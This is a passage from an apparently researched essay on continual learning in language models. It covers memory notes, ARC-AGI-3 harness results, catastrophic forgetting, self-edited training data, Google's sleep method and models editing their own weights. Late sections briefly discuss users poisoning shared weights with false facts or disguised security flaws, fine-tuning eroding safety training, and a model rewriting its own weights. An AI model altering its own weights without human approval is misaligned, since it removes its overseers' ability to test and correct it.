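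3. The window fills up, and the harness swaps the older part of the conversation for a summary, which engineers call compaction. A cruder harness simply deletes the oldest messages.
4. The session ends, and the window with it. At the start of the next one, the harness pastes in a short file of standing notes or a list of the files available.
5. The model asks for a file that looks relevant, or software searches the notes and pastes in the closest matches. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation.
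6. The agent restarts the database and the tests run. If the note turns out to be out of date, the model can rewrite it.

The second session takes less work than the first because a note from the first is available. Sunehag calls such a note "work-reducing information" and groups it with a chess player's table of solved endgames. But he also counts the work of finding and reading the note, so a large, badly organised collection of notes may save no work overall.

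Transformer argues that this isn't learning. It compares a model that relies on notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and can only check his notes and the clues tattooed on his body. The comparison is fair, but Leonard's tattoos do change how he behaves, and the agent's file changes how it behaves too. It is harder to say how much of what a person learns on the job would fit in such a file.

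### The saxophone

The best argument that notes are not enough comes from a blog post by Patel (2025). A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads these instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched a saxophone. When that fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became, but Patel says it is the only way a user can teach an LLM anything.

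Patel spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast. He tried to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors started with less raw knowledge than the models but became extremely good by noticing small things about him and his audience. Patel agrees that a model improves within a session. When he rewrites its bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next paragraph get better. But he complains that this understanding disappears when the session ends, and that a written summary would lose most of it.

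In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replies that a hundred hours isn't much and that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who don't use the technology fully. He may be right about some of the transcripts. But his reply doesn't answer the saxophone analogy, because even a teacher who had practiced writing instructions for ten thousand hours couldn't teach a pupil to play through written instructions alone.

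Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger reply in the comments. He thinks that something other than an inability to learn on the job holds the models back on most useful tasks. At the time, they could not match a human programmer given three hours for a task, which he attributed to the models getting confused and performing poorly as agents. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning, with a little RL, would probably fix Patel's podcasting problems, though that means changing the weights. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* accepted that the gap was real but expected it to close sooner. Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and the co-author gave the same chance for the end of 2028.

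One weakness of the analogy is that Patel's pupils are all beginners, whereas an LLM has already practised writing and programming an enormous amount. A professional saxophonist who read that the hall echoes and the drummer rushes would play better that evening. Notes work well when the reader has the skill and lacks only the details of the situation, but they work badly for a skill the reader has never practised, especially one that nobody can put into words. Much of what a new employee has to learn is details of the first kind.

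Henry Molaison's mirror drawing improved with practice that he couldn't remember. An agent with a file of notes has the opposite problem, because it has a record of its practice but hasn't been changed by it as he was.

### ARC-AGI-3

The saxophone thought experiment doesn't show how well real models learn something new while their weights are fixed. The most direct test of that so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that Chollet's organisation released in March 2026 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

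The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and must find out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine rules the player has already met. The games wait for the player's move, so reaction time doesn't matter. The designers deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones.

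The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a system completes, the Foundation divides a human player's number of actions by the system's number and squares the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A system that tries every possibility therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually succeeds. Using fewer actions than the person earns a little extra credit, and later levels count for more.

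The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, and an average person would score much lower than 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

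When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent on a private set. ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 reports a July score of 30.16 per cent for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model in two different harnesses.

The rise from March to September comes from comparing models with different weights, so it shows that developers got better at training models to learn new games. Learning with fixed weights happens only within each game, where Astra starts without knowing the rules and has to work them out as it plays. With the better harness and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

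Developers may have trained the models on similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' private code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Practice on similar games could teach a model good habits of exploration, but not the rules of a private game that the developers had never seen. The model would still have to work those out while playing.

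The difference between Astra's two scores is more informative, because both came from the same weights. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

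| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, better memory added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as many outlets did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

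OpenAI had found the cause in July, while investigating why Sol did so badly. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI stood to benefit from that finding, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

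ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with it. It has good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. One built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one public game but left it at 0 on another, which suggests that the researchers had built knowledge of particular games into the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge and only lets the model keep its own reasoning, as the human testers did, so it is the fairer harness for comparing Astra with people.

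The experiment counts against premise 2. The same frozen weights supported much more learning when the system kept more of its own reasoning, so nobody could have predicted from the weights alone how well Astra learns. It also weakens Patel's claim that written instructions are all a user can pass on. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. A saved program doesn't depend on the next reader's skill the way written instructions do. Patel's pupils would do much better if each could use a machine, left by the previous one, that played the difficult bars.

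But these games follow fixed rules, and the designers meant people to finish each one in about 20 minutes. A player doesn't need anything from one game to do well at the next. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can improve over months, as Patel's editors did by picking up preferences that nobody had set out as a rule.

EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the September figures on 28 October. Newer models have since come out, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which both appear in the late-November rankings in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Those rankings measure which answers users prefer, so they don't help answer this question. Scores on the Standard harness can still improve, but there is almost no room for improvement with the Provider Adapter.

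### Length, cost and lost detail

A context window of two million tokens would hold less than six weeks of conversation at a job. Someone who spent six hours a day in conversation, at 150 words a minute, would get through 54,000 words a day, or about 70,000 tokens. Documents and pictures would fill the window sooner. Even when everything fits, OpenAI says a full window can slightly impair performance, and gives this as one reason for compaction.

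Long windows are also expensive. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so twice as much text means about four times as many comparisons. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished. A good memory can save money. The adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens than the Standard harness on the games that both completed, because Astra repeated less of its earlier work.

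Compaction makes room and reduces the cost, but it loses detail. In Patel's example from Claude Code, he and the agent would struggle to work out an improvement to a program, and after the next compaction the agent would often undo it because the summary had left out the reason for the change. Whoever writes a summary has to guess what will matter later. An instruction to include every reason would help in this case, but a summary that included everything would be as long as the original. Patel expects the problem to be worse outside programming, where less of the work is in text.

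A defender of premise 2 can still argue that a system with fixed weights can't build up months of small, mostly unwritten lessons the way a good employee does. This claim is much weaker than saying the system cannot learn from experience, but it is close to what Patel and Sutton care about, and a 20-minute game can't refute it.

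## Changing the weights after deployment

If months of small lessons won't fit in a file of notes, a developer could try to put them in the weights. Premise 1 of the no-path argument is that developers train a model once and then keep its weights fixed. That fairly describes the models behind most chatbots between releases. But the premise supports a claim about what the technology can achieve only if developers have to keep the weights fixed, rather than choosing to because it suits them.

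A developer can run gradient descent on a model that is already in use. The investor Sonya Huang made this point in Sequoia Capital's interview with Sutton and Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and asked whether the obstacle was the algorithm or practical matters such as infrastructure and privacy. Javed called it "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He said that a developer can update a whole model on one new example, but that the update damages what the model had already learned.

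### Why new training erases old knowledge

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an early case of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after teaching a small neural network to add. They trained it on sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 4 and 7 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on sums that contain a 2, and it quickly lost the sums it had already learned, whereas a child who moves on to adding 2 does not forget how to add 1.

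It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. The gradient of the error is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how fast the error rises as that weight increases. A training step on new material changes the weights by −η × g(new), where η is the size of the step and g(new) is the gradient of the error on the new material. If the step is small, the error on the old material changes by about

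change in old error ≈ −η × [g(old) · g(new)]

The dot product in the brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The new lesson improves the old skill if the dot product is positive, leaves it unchanged if it is zero, and makes it worse if it is negative.

For example, a network might have only two weights, with an old gradient of (1, 0), a new gradient of (−2, 1) and a step size of 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2, so the step raises the old error by 0.2. It lowers the new error by 0.5. The old error rises because the step increases the first weight, which lowers the new error but raises the old one.

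The formula is only a first-order approximation, and it can make the first step look harmless. After thorough training on the old material, the old gradient is close to zero, and so is the dot product. But the first step moves the weights away from the point where the old error was lowest. The old gradient then grows, and further steps in the same direction do more and more damage. The old examples are no longer in the training data, so nothing moves the weights back.

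The effect can be drastic in large networks too. Anurup Ganguli, an independent researcher, trained a model with the design of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B from scratch, first on prose, then on Python code, then on mathematics. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) reports that after the Python phase, he gave the model the opening of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence, and it continued in Python.

Ganguli's model had little prose in its original training data, which made it prone to forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes milder losses in models trained normally. In one study, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, and among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Another study found that some of this forgetting is "spurious", meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.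 Some retraining restores the lost performance, and freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this kind of forgetting.

### Remedies in ordinary use

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which researchers call replay. Another is to freeze the weights that matter most for the old skill. Both work in the two-weight example, though both have drawbacks.

| Training step | Change in old error | Change in new error |
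|---|---|---|
| New material only | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| One part old, one part new | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Two parts old, one part new | 0 | −0.1 |
| New material only, first weight frozen | 0 | −0.1 |

In this case, fully protecting the old skill makes the new learning five times slower. A model with billions of weights has more room to avoid a conflict, but the trade-off remains. Researchers call it the stability-plasticity dilemma.

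Replay works well when a developer has the old data and plenty of new text. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites a method that mixes in a small share of the original data and raises the step size again at the start of the new phase. With this method, models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old ones. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples, apparently because the model learns from its own answers and so stays closer to its earlier behaviour.

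A third method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the whole model and trains a small set of extra weights alongside it. Transformer compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, and says each set takes about as much memory as a short iPhone video. LoRA suits small changes, but no reasonable number of these sets would teach a model a completely different subject.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the drawbacks of these methods. Replay requires storing the old data, which takes space and may breach people's privacy. Systems with a separate module for each task forget very little, but what they learn in one module is less likely to help with a task in another. That is a loss for a system that is supposed to be general, because much of the value of experience is that it helps with other tasks.

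Developers can already add knowledge to a trained model without seriously degrading it if they collect a lot of material, mix it carefully and check the result. They don't yet have a reliable way for a model to learn from a single sequence of experiences, as an employee does.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains on one thing after another can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, a network learned thousands of small tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. According to a preprint of the work, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's.

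A new network starts with random weights, so its units (the small components that each compute one number) respond to many different things, and training can build on the useful units. As training continues, this variety is lost because some units stop responding to anything and others come to duplicate one another.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a replacement step to ordinary gradient descent. The algorithm tracks how much each unit contributes to the output and periodically replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. The new units don't affect the output at first, and gradient descent gradually strengthens the ones that help. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the researchers ran them.

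This restores the capacity to learn but doesn't prevent forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that preventing forgetting requires a separate step size for each weight, so that training on a new example changes a few weights a lot and most of them hardly at all. The frozen weight in the table has a step size of zero. Nobody can choose billions of step sizes by hand, so the algorithm has to learn them while it learns the weights. Javed said that the method therefore can't be applied to an existing LLM and that a developer would have to train a new model from the start.

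Sutton, the best-known defender of the no-path argument, calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to have much better algorithms within a couple of years. This is only a plan, since he and Javed have not yet trained a large model this way. But his optimism matters for the argument because he thinks the fixed weights in premise 1 are a fault in today's algorithms that a better way of training neural networks would correct.

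### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed use the big world hypothesis, which Javed has set out in a paper, to explain why even a well-trained model would need to keep learning. The hypothesis is that the world contains many other agents, each about as complex as the learner, so no agent can model all of it accurately. Every agent has to rely on severe approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

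An agent with limited capacity can need to keep learning even in a world that never changes. Suppose the world is the curve y = x², and the agent can store only a straight line. The best line has a slope of 2 near x = 1 and a slope of 10 near x = 5, so an agent that moves from x = 1 to x = 5 has to learn a new line, although the curve is the same. If it stopped learning at x = 1, it would do badly at x = 5, and a single line fitted to the whole curve would do badly almost everywhere.

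Javed uses the hypothesis to argue against training on artificial data. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation this way, experts would first have to work out what data to generate, and the drone could then do only what they had understood. He would prefer the drone to learn from its own flights. Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers repeatedly find where the simulation differs from real roads and correct it, so people are doing the learning he wants the machine to do.

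The hypothesis is plausible, and it is a strong reason to think that a capable agent has to keep adapting. But it doesn't show that the weights have to change. An agent could keep its general knowledge fixed and work out what it needs for its current situation in its context window. Javed accepts that some things can stay in context, but says that the weights must be able to change as well. He gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine notes in a context window producing such a deep change to a skill that had worked for 20 years.

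The hypothesis also doesn't establish how much adaptation a particular job needs. Although no model can represent the whole world, one may be able to represent everything a clerk needs to know to process invoices.

### Training data that the model writes for itself

Training a model only on the original text of a document is a poor way to teach it the document's contents. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on invented facts. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it, but they scored 27.4 points lower when they had to use it to answer other questions. When the training text restated each fact in many different ways, the gap shrank to 5.4 points.

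Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had the model produce the restatements itself. Their method is called SEAL.

1. The model reads a new passage and generates a "self-edit", which contains training text based on the passage and can also set the step size and the number of training rounds.
2. Software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit by ordinary gradient descent.
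3. The software tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without letting it see the passage again.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that led to better answers, so that it gets better at writing them.

Zweiger told MIT News that he hoped the model would learn to make the best kind of study sheet. In the main test, the model answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the bare passages and 47.0 per cent after training on self-edits. That is a substantial gain, but the model still wrongly answered more than half of the questions about passages it had just trained on. SEAL also didn't prevent forgetting. When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, the model's answers about the earlier passages got worse.

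The 2026 experiment on invented facts tracked each one through 20 to 100 later rounds of writing to see whether weights can accumulate facts this way. Its abstract calls the question "undecided".

### Fast and slow weights

The brain deals with the same problem by using more than one memory system. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly, much as an artificial network does in training. Henry Molaison lost much of his hippocampus but kept his neocortex.

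Google has tried several such designs. Titans, from December 2024, pairs a small memory network with a large frozen one. The small network changes its own weights during use when it encounters something surprising. Strictly speaking, this contradicts premise 1. When Huang asked Sutton whether changing a small number of weights would be enough, Sutton replied that training an LLM had involved creating new concepts, and that he wanted this to continue rather than happen only once.

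Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea from two speeds to many. Its Hope architecture contains a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might change after every few hundred tokens and another only after several million. The fast blocks hold recent information, and the slow ones hold knowledge that a single conversation barely affects.

That design needs a way to move information from the fast blocks to the slow ones. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described one in a post on 27 October 2026, which Search Engine Journal covered. The model alternates between being awake, when it takes in new information and holds it in its fast memory, and being asleep, when it takes no input. During sleep, the software first activates small groups of unused weights in the slower blocks and trains them to reproduce what the fast memory holds. The new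 knowledge therefore gets its own weights and doesn't overwrite anything, and the fast memory is free for the next waking period. In the next stage, called dreaming, the model generates practice examples that mix different fields of knowledge and trains on the ones that a filter selects as useful.

Google tested the method on open Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. In one test, a model learned to translate several languages it had never seen, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning, it forgot the earlier languages, but with the sleep method its performance hardly dropped. The sleep method also worked better than ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier self-editing method for teaching the model facts from documents.

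This is one of the more promising results, because it deals directly with forgetting over a sequence of lessons. But the new facts came from documents the researchers chose, not from a model's work for a user. Google hasn't said how much computing each sleep phase takes or whether it will use the method in its products, and no outside group has repeated the tests. The groups of unused weights must also run out eventually if the model keeps learning, unless it moves or discards some old knowledge.

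### A claim to have stopped forgetting

Ganguli claims to have gone further with TFGN, an addition to an ordinary transformer that he published in May 2026. He says it lets a model train on one kind of text after another and forget almost nothing, without replaying earlier data and without labels identifying each kind of text.

He measures forgetting by backward transfer, the average relative change in how well the model predicts each earlier kind of text after training on the later ones. A score of zero means no forgetting, and −0.10 means the predictions got about 10 per cent worse. When he added TFGN to the already trained LLaMA 3.1 8B and trained it on a billion tokens each of prose, Python and mathematics, backward transfer was −0.007. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed at about 0.51 throughout.

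The baseline that ended up writing Python scored −0.374, but it had started from random weights, so the two figures aren't comparable. A TFGN model that also started from random weights scored −0.095, about four times better. In a smaller network trained on six kinds of text, TFGN scored −0.083 and ordinary fine-tuning scored −1.170. The TFGN version had about twice as many weights, though, and its best improvement on a newly trained kind of text was 67 per cent, against 85 per cent for the ordinary version. Some of its stability may therefore come from having more weights and from learning less.

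Ganguli attributes the effect to gradients from different kinds of text being nearly at right angles, so that their dot product is close to zero. By the formula above, a method that prevents forgetting should have this property. But he keeps the mechanism secret and offers access only under a confidentiality agreement, so other researchers can't yet verify his claims about TFGN.

### Editing the weights by hand

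In November 2026, two research groups changed the weights of finished models without training. The first, led by Rikiya Takehi at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and a Python environment to study them in.

The small model had a known fault of repeating the same piece of reasoning until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. This happened in 93 per cent of its answers on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. According to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra traced the loops to a direction in two of the model's layers and adjusted 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1 per cent, and the score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The business magazine Инк reports that the session took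 about 20 hours.

The small model didn't learn any mathematics from this. It could already solve the problems but rarely finished an answer. When the researchers tried the same thing on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which seldom gets stuck in loops, they found no significant improvement, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra have no single cause that an edit could remove. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same.

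Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model had edited itself. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and five other universities, used Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. It could write code to change the weights and could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original. The software blocked gradients and every form of training. It then tested the finished edit once on practice problems the model hadn't used, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

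In the first eight sessions under these rules, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Fan and colleagues then tested the three edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2 per cent right.

| Session | Gain in the check before submission | Accuracy on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
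| 8 | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's gains do not build on one another, and the paper's appendix confirms it. Every session started from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the 63.8 per cent came from session 8 alone. The abstract suggests otherwise, because it says that each edit improved on the last and that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions.

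The steady rise also depends on luck. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so any order was equally likely, and three different results would rise steadily one time in six. The check before submission compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit already in use, so the chart would have shown a fall if session 8 had come before session 2. Selecting the edit that scored best in the check would have kept session 2's and discarded the better one.

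The 6.6-point gain is too large to be due to chance. Most of it seems to come from the same kind of repair as in the MIT experiment, since the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. The smaller models in the family did much worse, and the 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that reduced its score from 47.5 per cent to zero.

Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to start a session from an already edited model. Their paper is evidence that a model can repair a fault in itself. Evidence of continual learning would require several sessions in a row, each starting from the previously edited model, and tests of skills other than mathematics. One advantage of this approach over notes is that a change to the weights adds no computation to later answers.

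### Why companies keep the weights fixed

Even if the problem of forgetting were fully solved, a company would have reasons not to let its chatbot's weights change with every conversation. If the user's correction that her firm's third quarter ends on 31 December went into weights that everyone shares, it would be wrong for most other firms. It might also reveal something about her business to a competitor. Chen and colleagues point out that privacy rules already prevent developers from collecting much sensitive and proprietary data for training. Private conversations contain a lot of such data.

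A company could avoid both problems by giving each customer a separate copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a model the size of Fan and colleagues' would take about 54 gigabytes, while a set of LoRA weights would take far less. The main reason for customers to share weights is therefore to save money, and keeping small changes separate for each customer is affordable.

Hostile users are a harder problem, because they could do subtler things than teach a chatbot racism, such as feeding it false facts about a company or a security flaw disguised as good programming. A falsehood in the weights is harder to find and delete than one in a memory file. According to Search Engine Journal, corrections in Google's sleep method are easy until the model next sleeps. After that, a correction would require removing one fact from the weights without harming the rest, and nobody has a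 dependable way to do that.

A company tests a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and the results apply only to the weights it tested. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites evidence that training a model on a series of new tasks weakens its safety training as well as its general ability, even if nobody intends any harm. If the weights changed every night, the company would have to repeat the tests every night, and if every customer had a separate copy, it would have to test every copy. Fan and colleagues themselves say that a person should approve every new version a model makes of itself.

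These reasons would apply to any system that learned on the job, including the kind Sutton wants to build. Employers face milder versions of these problems with people, who also pick up bad habits and reveal secrets, so they supervise them. But unlike one employee's bad habit, a fault in shared weights reaches every user at once.

### Weights that already change

Companies change the weights between releases. Transformer says developers update a model by retraining it on everything it learned before together with the new material, which is slow and expensive. With replay, developers can instead continue training from the existing weights, and Ganguli says the leading laboratories regularly do this with about a trillion tokens of new text.

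Cursor updates its autocomplete model, Tab, much more often. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In a blog post in September 2025, Cursor said that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that it released new versions several times a day, each trained on how users had responded to the one before. It explained the training with a simple example. If an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and making no suggestion earns nothing, the average reward for a suggestion that users accept with probability p is

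0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor said that a version trained by this method made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

Javed accepts Tab as an example of continual learning, which makes it a counterexample to premise 1 if the premise covers everything that companies sell. Frequent updates are practical for Tab because it does one narrow job, each suggestion gets clear feedback within seconds, and so many people use it that a single update can average over a huge number of examples. Javed says this averaging also protects the model from forgetting. A lawyer's AI assistant has none of these advantages. It may see only one case of a certain kind in a month, and feedback on its advice may take a year.

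### The prediction for 2026

Some people at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved quickly. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that it was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas then predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The research published by the end of November 2026 doesn't support his claim, if "solved" means that a general model keeps learning in its weights without losing what it knew. In July the study of invented facts still called the basic question undecided. In October Google's best method was an experiment on small models. In November Fan and colleagues described a language model as something developers train once and then freeze, and presented their own work as a first step away from that. Anthropic may have made progress that it hasn't published.

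Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, and he might accept less. If users found that a model with good notes learned well enough on the job, he could say the problem was solved in practice, though Sutton would not agree.

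## Goals and decisions

Premise 3 of the no-path argument is that a system trained to imitate has no goals and so cannot make decisions. Lacking goals would be a problem even for a model whose weights kept changing, because it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his September 2025 conversation with Patel, he argued roughly as follows.

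1. An LLM learns to predict the next token. This isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.
2. Without a goal, no output is right or wrong, or even better or worse than another.
3. If no output is right or wrong, nothing that happens afterwards can count as feedback on it.
4. Without feedback, the system can't learn from experience.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem from the start by giving the program rewards to pursue, as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports from one of Sutton's lectures.

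Step 4 doesn't follow on Sutton's own account of learning. He told Patel that an agent learns most of what it knows about the world by doing things and seeing what happens, and that reward is only a small part of this. A system without a goal could learn this way, by checking its predictions against what happens. So Sutton also needs to claim that an LLM predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said a reply that differed from its prediction wouldn't surprise it, because nothing in the model would change as a result. His argument then depends again on the model's weights being fixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against that argument, because Astra worked out unfamiliar games from the effects of its own moves.

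Step 1 describes pretraining better than it describes how models are used. When a model in a harness generates a command to delete a file, the harness deletes the file, and the model's next input depends on the result.

Sutton also denies that imitation is basic to how animals learn, since nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but considers such copying a small addition to trial and error. Whichever of them is right about animals, a young hunter who copies every step still has the goal of eating. A learner that imitates can therefore have goals, though they have to come from something other than imitation.

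### What training with rewards changes

An LLM's goals could come from the training with rewards that follows pretraining. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it seemed to have the goal of getting mathematics problems right.

The two kinds of training adjust the weights, θ, to maximise different quantities:

prediction: the average of log π(x), over texts x that people wrote

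reward: the average of r(y), over texts y that the model itself generates

Here π(x) is the probability the model gives to text x, and r(y) is the reward for text y. Suppose that 90 per cent of replies on a programming forum recommend a repair that fails, and 10 per cent recommend one that works. A model that did perfectly on the prediction objective would recommend the bad repair 90 per cent of the time. If the reward is 1 for a working repair and 0 for a failed one, a model that did perfectly on the reward objective would always recommend the good repair.

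The training steps are closely related. In their simplest form, they change the weights in these directions:

prediction: ∇ log π(x)

reward: (r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Both steps can make a text more probable, but the reward step can also make a text less probable if its reward is below the baseline. The model can therefore learn from its own failures and move away from what people usually write.

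Training on reward doesn't usually move a model away from imitation entirely. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use a common version of the reward objective that subtracts a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a frozen earlier copy. In the forum example, the share of good repairs that maximises this objective is 45 per cent if β is 0.5 and 94 per cent if β is 0.2. So "trained to imitate" in premise 3 is a matter of degree, which the developer sets by choosing β.

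Sutton answered Patel that mathematics is different. He said that the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the empirical world. In 2026 he explained more fully to Sequoia Capital that people already know exactly what each move in Go or each step of a proof leads to, so a program can plan with rules it was given. Elsewhere, a program must first learn what its actions lead to and then plan with what it has learned. He said that no system does both, but allowed that there might be a counterexample. Google DeepMind's MuZero is a good candidate, since it learned a model of Atari games and used it to plan. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system learns and plans this way with abstractions it discovered itself.

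Sutton concedes that in mathematics LLMs "can have a goal to find the proof", so he accepts that a model that began by imitating people can have a goal. The remaining dispute is about how far training can give such models goals outside mathematics. Cursor's Tab shows that it can do so to some extent, because Tab's reward depends on whether programmers accept its suggestions, which nobody can calculate in advance.

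Sutton can still object that the rewards usually stop when the developer releases the model. A chatbot that helps someone write a letter of condolence never gets a score for it. An agent repairing a program does get feedback, because the user's request sets a standard and the test results appear in its context window. In many jobs, though, feedback is late, unclear or missing. People have this problem too, for example when a doctor never sees a patient again.

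### What counts as a decision

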